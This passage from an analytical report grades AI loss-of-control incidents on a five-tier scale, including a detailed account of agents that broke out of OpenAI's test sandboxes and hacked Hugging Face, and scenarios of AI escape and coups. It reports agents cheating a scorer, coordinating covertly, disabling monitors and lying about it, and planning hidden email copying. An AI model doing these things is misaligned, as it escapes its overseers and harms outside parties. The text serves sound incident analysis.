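This is only an illustration, because the sample is small and was chosen because something was known about each case. The perfect score also comes largely from how the table treats organisations with several roles. In the last four rows, one company's failure appears three times, which makes a cumulative pattern almost inevitable. Other defensible choices give very different results.

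| How we code the eight events | Errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 0 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Enter each organisation once, in its highest role | 12 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Count every event as a loss for the developer too | 4 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Leave out every "no role" entry | 0 of 18 | 1.00 |

If we enter each organisation only once, six of the eight events have only one loss, and it is not the user's. Each of those six produces two errors. This coding is defensible, because OpenAI lost control of its agents once and it is odd to record that as three losses.

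We could also argue that the developer lost control in every case, because it trained a model that disobeyed. The deleted emails and the gym booking would then count as losses of control for the user and the developer but not the deployer. Each would add two errors, lowering the coefficient to the customary threshold of 0.90. All eight events would be at tier 3, so the gym booking would rank the same as the Hugging Face breach. Uuk and colleagues' definition supports this coding only if the disobedience is part of a pattern.

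Leaving out the "no role" entries returns the coefficient to 1.00, but only because every remaining entry is "lost". It would be 1.00 with the five parties in any order.

### Which codings are open to dispute

The grading of the two tier 1 cases depends on who counts as the deployer. Neither case seems to have involved an organisation that set the agent's permissions, so the table gives the deployer no role. But the owner of a personal agent usually sets its permissions as well as its tasks. If that makes the owner the deployer too, both owners lost control as user and as deployer, and both events move up to tier 2. Many of the Observatory's cases could move the same way, which would leave tier 1 mostly for employees using their employers' agents.

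The gym member may not have lost control. They never told the agent to stop, so we can't say they tried and failed. The table records a loss because the agent finished acting before the member could respond, but "unknown" would also be a reasonable entry.

PocketOS got its data back, so a grader who looks only at the outcome could call the deletion a lapse. The objection from the AISI case applies here too, because the recovery depended on another company. It is also unclear who the developer was. Anthropic trained the model, but Cursor built the agent around it and may have had more say over what the agent was allowed to do. The scale has no separate place for a company that builds an agent around another company's model.

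In the AISI runs, Anthropic and OpenAI arguably gave up part of their control when some of their safeguards were switched off. They have no role in the table, although they may still have been able to cut off access to their models.

The most consequential dispute is over the Medicare portal. If we decided that the Australian government had also lost control, the event would rise from tier 3 to tier 4. The coefficient wouldn't change, because the pattern would still be cumulative. A reader who looked only at the coefficient wouldn't know that graders disagreed about whether a state had lost control of AI.

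Better disclosure would settle some of these disputes. According to IT Brew, only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. When a company publishes neither, two careful graders can assign different tiers that both fit the available evidence. Anyone who keeps a register should have at least two people code each case separately and publish how often they disagree.

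### Most of the victims have no tier

In six of the eight events, the agent acted against an outside party: the gym member who lost a place, the project's maintainer, Services Australia, the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, the German wiki and Hugging Face. Eight chosen cases can't establish how common this is, but it was also frequent in TechRadar's count, where roughly half of about 30 disclosed accounts involved an agent reaching an outside party. That count appears in an opinion piece by a security executive who argues that official guidance neglects victims, so someone else should repeat the count.

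In the one incident that scored 8 out of 9 in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh turned it down. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh controlled what went into the library but had no control over the agent, so on the scale this counts as a loss of control by the agent's owner, even though the agent attacked Shambaugh.

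Outside parties also helped notice or limit four of the eight events. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, independent researchers found the posts on the German wiki, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and Railway recovered the database. A company that used the scale to decide whom to call would start with the user, then try the deployer and the developer, and might never think of the people who had already seen the problem.

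Adding a sixth tier wouldn't solve this, because outside parties have no natural place in the order. They include a person on a gym waiting list and a government agency, and neither is above or below a developer. They also lose something other than control of the agent. The wiki's owners lost control of their site, but they never controlled OpenAI's agents. National Law Review's account of the federal guidance makes a similar distinction between cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, and control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both. An incident record could follow this distinction by listing the five parties' control over the agent and, separately, what outside parties lost.

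Investigators could test how much this matters with a register they didn't compile, such as *The Agent Incident Registry*. For each harmful event, they would record whether it affected an outside party, whether that party noticed before the developer did and whether it helped to stop the agent. If only a few events affected outsiders, a note beside the tier would be enough. If about half did, as TechRadar's count suggests, the tier alone would leave out the main victim in a large share of incidents.

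### Entering a government website is not taking control from a government

The Medicare breach doesn't belong in tier 4, though it is the incident graders are most likely to put there, because an AI agent got into a government computer system without permission. The breach affected Services Australia only as the owner of a website. The Australian government's power to govern AI lies in its laws, courts, regulators and police, and there is no sign that the agent weakened any of them.

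Entering a public website should not be enough for tier 4, because an agent that got into a national park's booking page would then outrank one whose developer had lost all ability to shut it down. Digital Trends mentions that swarms of agents also targeted the websites of three US federal agencies, and under that rule each of those events would count as the United States losing control of AI.

A grader can record at most that Australia's control over the agent was untested, because the government never had the chance to use its powers. It didn't know about the agent for 84 days, which was a serious failure of detection. The delay supports the argument that Australia had no control in practice during that time, but it doesn't show that the government's powers would have failed.

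A grader could also check this claim by noting, for every recorded incident that involves a public body, whether the body owned the system the agent entered, was running the agent itself, or was trying to use its legal powers to stop it. Services Australia owned the system, and the AI Security Institute was running the agents. Only a public body that tried to use its legal powers and failed would be evidence for tier 4, and none of the eight events includes one. The grade might differ if an agent got into systems that a government would need to issue or enforce an order, such as a regulator's case files or a police communications network, because the break-in itself could make it harder for the government to stop the agent.

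## What happens to the scale when a developer uses the AI itself?

Suppose the firm that trained the purchasing agent also uses it to restock the firm's own supply cupboard. As in any internal deployment, the manager who types "stop", the administrator who can suspend the agent and the engineers who can withdraw the model all work for the same company.

If graders treat the company as one party, it loses control as user, deployer and developer all at once, so any loss is tier 3. If they treat the manager as a separate user, the event can still be tier 1. The definitions allow both readings, because a user can be a person but a developer is always a company.

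When a developer uses its own AI, there is also no outside customer. In the original office example, the company had its own logs, a bill from the supplier and a good reason to complain. Here, nobody outside the developer has such records, and an agent can go wrong for weeks before anyone else finds out.

OpenAI's self-reported figures suggest how much activity there is to watch. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an AI monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions by the company's internal coding agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI later searched "billions" of evaluation and training runs for past incidents. Neither figure measures the share of OpenAI's work that the agents do.

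### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. All the agents could install software from one internal package server.

Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was selling to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the outside investigation for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

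OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to the spring. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The package server crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had administrator rights over it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were talking to each other.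 Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

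Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attackers were its own agents.

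OpenAI's alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking its own research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

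### What OpenAI could and could not still do

OpenAI could still switch its agents off. On 20 July, its responders blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, they had locked away the weights and reported that every job using that family of models had been shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down a version it had missed.

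But it couldn't take back the code and data that the agents had copied, or stop an attack it didn't know about. In the control loop, the off switch worked, but sensing and decision-making failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The agents got past limits that belonged to several organisations:

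- OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another;
- JFrog, which makes the package server's software, had flaws in it that nobody had yet found;
- Hugging Face had restricted access to its production systems and private code;
- some Hugging Face users had passwords or other credentials exposed online.

OpenAI had also run these tests without the safeguards it uses on its commercial products, partly to measure the models' full ability, and without the monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors after learning what the agents had done.

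Most of what we know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and accepted free use of its models but no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the later attack on its systems. Hugging Face's announcement does independently confirm that the victim noticed first.

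### Did OpenAI lose control of its own computers?

Stuart Russell said that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times. He said the agents that had broken into Hugging Face "came back" and took over a large part of OpenAI too.

The technical report supports him on the main point. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster that ran virtual machines for research. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Agents had earlier held administrator rights over the package server for about nine days before the rebuild, and they regained those rights on 13 July. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) also treats this as a breach of the company's own systems.

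The 19 July activity included a separate test run, in which agents based on a different internal model found and reused keys that the earlier agents had left behind, so "came back" is misleading. There is also no good evidence for "a large part of OpenAI". The company says its products and customer data were unaffected, and it has not published the cluster's size relative to the rest of its computers.

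Two parties can also have administrator rights at once. OpenAI no longer controlled who had access to the cluster, but it could still lock the agents out, and it began doing so five and a half hours after the alert. A lenient grader could call 19 July a lapse, since the company could replace the stolen secrets and rebuild the cluster. We would call it a loss of control over one research cluster, because the agents could act freely in it before anybody stepped in. Russell is right that a developer lost control of some of its own infrastructure, but his description makes the loss sound larger than the published evidence shows.

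### Smaller failures inside OpenAI

In later incidents at OpenAI, the control loop failed at different points. On 20 September, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. This time OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

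In October, the agents interfered with sensing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs. In one, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. In the other, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

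On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case in which it kept control. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run on 17 October was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After a routine step that replaced its working history with a summary, it instead wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but isn't sure.

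The October email case has no tier because no party lost control. But it resembles the early stages of the July breach, since in both an internal research model drifted from its task. OpenAI's monitoring covered the October run, but its reasoning monitors weren't running on the July tests.

### Who is supposed to be in control inside a developer?

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues study this setting using a hypothetical but typical developer. They define internal loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. One of the six possible losses they list, L-6, is the loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or codebase.

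Under the definition, a developer that can halt every agent but can't find and undo the changes they have made has still lost control. By this standard, the agents' takeover of the package server comes close to L-6. OpenAI rebuilt the server, but agents soon got past its limits again.

Carlucci and colleagues model the company as a hierarchy of controllers. Safety and security staff oversee a software engineer, the engineer directs a coding agent, and the agent changes the codebase. Each controller sends commands to the level below and needs feedback from it. If the commands or feedback are missing or late, the controller can fail even though no component has broken.

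For example, safety staff might shut down an agent after it has done damage. One cause is delay in the company's procedures. On 20 September, a person was reviewing the case within minutes, but the run continued for hours. Another cause is feedback within the company not reaching the right people. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board, but in July the leaders of the security response still didn't know about it.

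The researchers then looked for the people in charge. They treated developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws as if they were design documents, and checked whether somebody was responsible for each control action. Carlucci and colleagues found four actions with no named person or team:

- keeping the rules on agents' access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries;
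- pausing, restricting or rerouting agents;
- reporting incidents.

They also found a named controller with the authority to expand a deployment, but none with the authority to scale one back.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have an internal owner whom its public documents don't name. But at OpenAI, the gap seems to have existed at least partly inside the company too. After the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

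Carlucci and colleagues separate the developer's losses from society's, and that distinction matters here too. Suppose a coding agent gradually weakens the tests a developer runs before releasing a model. The developer loses a reliable set of tests, which it can rewrite in a few weeks. Everyone else may get a model that nobody has properly checked, and if a billion people use it, their loss could be far larger than the developer's. The five-tier scale would record only that the developer lost control.

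### Can we repair the scale by splitting the developer?

One possible fix is to divide tier 3 into the parts of a company that could each stop an agent. The engineer gives the agent its task, and the team runs the project. The security department watches systems across the company and can cut off access. Executives can halt a whole programme, and the board can overrule or replace the executives.

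The table shows the July breach regraded this way, using OpenAI's account. "Untested" means nobody called on that part of the company during the attack.

| Part of OpenAI | Before the attack | During the attack, 8–13 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Not reported | Lost | Regained when responders stopped the runs |
| Team | One team saw the message board and internet access in late May | Lost | Regained in the same way |
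| Security function | Let a run continue on 27 June, then took the server offline on 5 July | Lost | Regained, starting within hours of the alert |
| Executives | Not reported, though incident leaders didn't know about the board | Untested | Kept control and received regular reports |
| Board | Not reported | Untested | Its safety committee had oversight of the company's safety practices |

The security function is the highest part of OpenAI that clearly lost control. Naming it is more useful than saying "tier 3", because it shows that the failure went beyond one careless engineer but didn't leave the executives powerless. It also distinguishes the breach from the incident on 27 June, when the on-call staff knew about the run and could have stopped it. They had control, like the pharmacist who had a working lock but didn't use it.

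The split could also help a company see where a warning stopped being passed on. A record for late May would show that one team knew about the message board and that the security leaders did not. Somebody could then ask why the team's observation hadn't reached the leaders. A record that read only "the developer lost control" would not prompt that question.

But the five parts of the company don't make good new tiers. Executives and boards can seldom shut the AI down themselves. They rely on the security function's logs and staff, so if agents disable that function, the executives may lose control at the same moment. People with more authority also don't necessarily act faster. An on-call engineer can stop a run in minutes, but a board might need days to meet.

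The gaps that caused trouble between companies can also occur within one. When an agent switched off the security team's alerts in October, the programmer may still have been able to end the session. The highest-party reading would grade this as a loss of control by the security team, even if the programmer below it kept control. A developer with ten employees may not have a separate security team, in which case its grades wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's.

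Outsiders would seldom have enough information to use the split. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved. Without that access, most entries in a table like this one would be "not reported". The split would work better as a checklist for a company's own investigation than as a way to rank incidents in a public register.

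### When does an internal failure become a government's?

Governments usually learn about an internal failure from the developer or from a victim. Before 21 July, law enforcement had a report from Hugging Face about an unknown attacker, but had no reason to suspect a safety test. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the German wiki episode.

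The Medicare breach shows how slowly news of a breach can reach the people who need it. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the June breach internally by 12 August, about four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI caused most of the three-month delay, but the government added to it.

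Reporting laws help only if they cover internal use and the developer knows that something has happened. California's SB 53 addresses internal use by requiring large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. This is one of the duties for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no named owner.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the July breach. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July agents tampered with records of their own actions, so a regulator could try to use that category. OpenAI could reply that the agents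 were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, since Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but it may not cover the attack. The duties in the AI Act are for models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. The case for applying the Code is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, even though the version in the tests had fewer safeguards. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

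Carlucci and colleagues propose that regulators also ask for regular operating figures, such as how much agent activity the monitors cover and how long it takes to intervene after an alert. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. A regulator with those figures might have learned before July that some tests had no reasoning monitors.

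OpenAI has since offered more information voluntarily. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Cases involving third parties can take longer, and unfortunately these are often the ones a government most needs to hear about.

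California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. Inc. Russia reports that California is relying on unfair competition law and the threat to public safety, and wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. A dozen states, including California, are suing the company, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

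If a court orders OpenAI to change its tests and OpenAI complies, the government has shown that it can control internal deployment, though far too slowly to stop an attack. An internal failure becomes the government's concern as soon as it threatens people outside the company, but it reaches tier 4 only if the government's strongest powers fail. Nobody tried those powers in July. No official could have ordered OpenAI to stop a research model that only a few of its own staff used.

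### Are internal failures the most serious or the easiest to stop?

The strongest reason to worry about internal failures is that the agents can influence later models. An agent that goes wrong in a customer's office may waste the customer's resources, but one inside a developer may write the code, tests or training material for its successor.

The July breach provides some evidence for this. The research model's training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which became more common as training went on. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was available, and its agents set up the new board after OpenAI wiped the first. OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from the research model, so it evidently took the risk to later models seriously.

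Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version called codebase saturation. An agent writes code, a person approves it, and the agent then uses that code as a guide for its next task. Over months, more of the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgement, including its mistakes. The company could end up checking the agent against standards that the agent wrote. This can happen even if people can still switch the agent off and it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

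Internal failures are arguably the easiest to stop, because the developer holds the weights, the logs and the passwords. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR study of four developers, says the developers' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. The summary is no substitute for METR's own report, but OpenAI did shut down the research model, which fits the finding.

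Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long been sceptical that AI will escape human control, also stress that people could still intervene. According to The Indian Express, they accept that companies applied basic controls less well than the pair had expected. But the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and showed little sign of lasting goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for the harm their agents cause, including during internal development and testing.

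Both sides have a point, but the argument about easy shutdown depends on somebody noticing in time. OpenAI's incidents varied enormously in this respect.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time from noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | About 54 days | The breach was already over |
| July attack, counted from the agents' return to the internet | About 11 days | Five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs |
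| Public chatbot, September | About 15 minutes | Over two hours |

Four incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the table has only three because the published accounts don't give comparable times for the October email case. Still, in the two slowest cases, OpenAI took far longer to notice the problem than it would have needed to act on it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that monitoring systems inside developers caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them. Agents did this in the October coding jobs.

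We agree that a runaway agent is easy to stop once somebody has noticed it, but we think changes that outlast the agent are more worrying. Stopping the research model didn't show OpenAI which later models had learned from it or which code its agents had altered. An investigator should therefore record how long the developer took to notice the agent and to stop it, and whether the agent's outputs, code or weights had already gone into another model.

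## Can governments or humanity lose control without the lower tiers failing first?

None of the recorded incidents reached tier 4, so we can study the top two tiers only through scenarios. Four routes lead there:

- a climb, in which each party tries to contain a system and fails in turn;
- a jump, in which a system escapes its developer and nobody else has time to act;
- gradual disempowerment, in which everyone keeps control of their own AI systems while people together lose influence over society;
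- a coup, in which a small group keeps full control of an obedient system and uses it to displace a government.

A government can lose control in a coup even if every lower tier keeps control. Humanity can't lose control of a system that somebody can still stop, but it could lose control of where society is heading.

### The climb

Suppose the runaway purchasing agent ignores the manager's "stop", and the administrator suspends it but misses the forgotten login session. The developer cuts off the agent, but by then it has obtained a copy of its model and is running on servers rented with the company's money. A government orders the data centre to shut those servers down, but more copies are running abroad. Other states try to act together and also fail. In this example, each party has a chance to intervene before the next one is needed.

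*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes circuit breakers at three points in such an escalation: in a facility or organisation, across a nation and across the world. These are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market plunges. They suit accidents, because an accident usually ends once the connections between systems are broken. But a system working against its controllers may adapt to the cut-off.

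Even then, governments have considerable leverage, because an AI system needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to keep operating globally, though some of these may be enough for it to survive in one region. But cutting the power may not end the event. The system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the power returns, so a government might regain control for a week and then lose it again.

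### The jump

A jump straight to the higher tiers most naturally starts inside an AI developer, where one company is the user, the deployer and the developer. Suppose an agent copies the model's weights to outside machines on a Friday night, and the copies spread. By the time anyone tells a government, no single state can reach them all.

OpenAI's delays in noticing the July attack and the Medicare breach make the first part of this easy to imagine. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also describes a jump without an escape, in which many AI systems compete for a resource such as electricity or cash and use it up before people can step in.

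A loss at tier 5 includes governments by definition, so the jump does not skip tier 4, and its final record would match the climb's, with all five parties marked "lost". The jump does skip the period in which a government knows about the system and can still stop it, but only a record of when each party lost control would show this. In a climb, people can use the tier to see whom to call next, but in a jump there is nobody left to call, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

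A jump also requires much more of the AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that allowed it. In February 2026, the report's experts judged that models couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server.

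The July attack on Hugging Face makes the February assessment look a little dated, since breaking into machines may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. Holding on to them while companies and states try to take them back is harder, and OpenAI's agents didn't manage it even on OpenAI's own network.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can neglect people. AI could weaken both the steering and the dependence, and we may underestimate how much the dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

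Most people earn money by working, and firms decide what to make based on what people buy. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, but AI might eventually do nearly all mental work. Firms that kept human staff would then lose business to firms that didn't. As wages shrank, people's preferences would have less influence on what the economy produced. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

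Ideas have always needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it, which roughly limited how harmful a belief could be. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without a healthy community to carry it. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

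States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government that could replace them with machines would have less reason to fear refusal.

Repairing one of these systems can put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer needed their work.

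In this version of the office case, the manager's agent stops whenever the manager tells it to. The company can suspend the agent, the developer can withdraw the model, and the government can pass laws about both. But the company has let its human buyers go, the paper supplier has replaced its sales staff, and most of the government's revenue comes from AI firms. Each party controls its own systems, but no party can restore people's joint influence alone. A company that rehired its buyers, for example, would have higher costs than its rivals.

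The five-tier scale can't record this outcome, because tier 5 means that nobody can stop the system, and here people can all still stop their own systems. Recording it would require a separate entry for control over society's direction. For that entry, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a test under which survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A parliament that still meets and votes would not prove that people have kept real influence, since formal authority could outlast it.

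The lower tiers may eventually fail too, but only after the higher ones. After twenty years of running on AI, a company could be in a worse version of Klarna's position, with a working off switch that it couldn't use without closing the business.

Users may also lose some skill early on, though not enough to count as a tier 1 event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, connects such individual effects to larger-scale loss of control. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift from what people want while someone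 is nominally in charge of every assistant.

### How convincing is the gradual route?

One objection is that institutions keep each other in check, so that a government would rein in an economy that stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway government policy and public attitudes.

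A second objection is that people would notice and stop it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise a lost job or a lost vote, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural change. A shift driven by AI might feel like wanting different things. This worry is reasonable but hard to test, because a captured public would give the same survey answers as a contented one.

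In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives the most thorough criticism of gradual scenarios, which he thinks treat society as passive. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse and that they leave out the organised resistance that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and film and television writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect global, permanent disempowerment.

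Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. They also expect states that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Neither reply is decisive. A state would need to automate much of its policing before it could suppress a mass movement that way, and the movement might come first. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so his history of resistance doesn't show that it usually succeeds. His criticism most weakens the claim that the outcome would be global and permanent. The economic pressure could still be real in any country that failed to resist it.

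Another objection is that every AI system will have an owner, so power would only pass from some people to others. This holds only if owners keep real control. Competition could make ownership a formality, because an owner who checks every decision is slower than one who doesn't. If owners did keep real control, humanity as a whole would not have lost it, but a few people might have gained far too much.

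### The coup

Anyone who wants to seize or hold a country by force has always needed other people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can disobey or stand aside. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry that leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, that somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that others rely on, and that a small group could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

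Suppose the chief executive of a developer and a few colleagues use an unreleased model to break into military networks and take command of a country's drones. They are the user, the deployer and, in effect, the developer, and the model does exactly what they ask. The government's courts, police and army all fail to stop them. This is a tier 4 loss of control, because the government has lost control while the first three tiers have kept it. It isn't tier 5, because the plotters are part of humanity and can switch the model off.

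A secret loyalty would look quite different to an investigator. If an army's AI suddenly started obeying an engineer at its developer, then the officers using it, the army, the developer's management and the government could all lose control within an hour. The pattern would be cumulative, as in a climb or a jump, and people might mistake the AI for a runaway even though one person was giving it orders.

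The scale could miss a third version because it treats a government as one party. A president might use loyal AI systems in place of the civil servants and soldiers who would have refused an unlawful order, and then ignore parliament and the courts. The government's control over its AI systems would not have weakened.

Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a coup is not loss of control if the AI system follows the plotters' orders, because the system is still under someone's control. It doesn't meet Uuk and colleagues' definition either if the developer can still steer its model. But a displaced government has lost control, just as the delivery company lost control of its stolen truck even though the thief was driving it perfectly well. It makes sense to record a coup as the government's loss and to name the people who gained control.

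Keeping coups separate from runaway systems matters because the remedies can conflict. Making AI more obedient helps prevent a climb or a jump, but it makes a coup easier unless the system also refuses unlawful orders, whoever gives them. A coup could also lead to everyone losing control, including the plotters. If they have replaced their soldiers and officials with AI, few people are left to check it, so if the system had aims of its own, they would have given it control of the country.

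### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens without any such behaviour.

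| Route | User, deployer and developer | Government | Humanity | Active or passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
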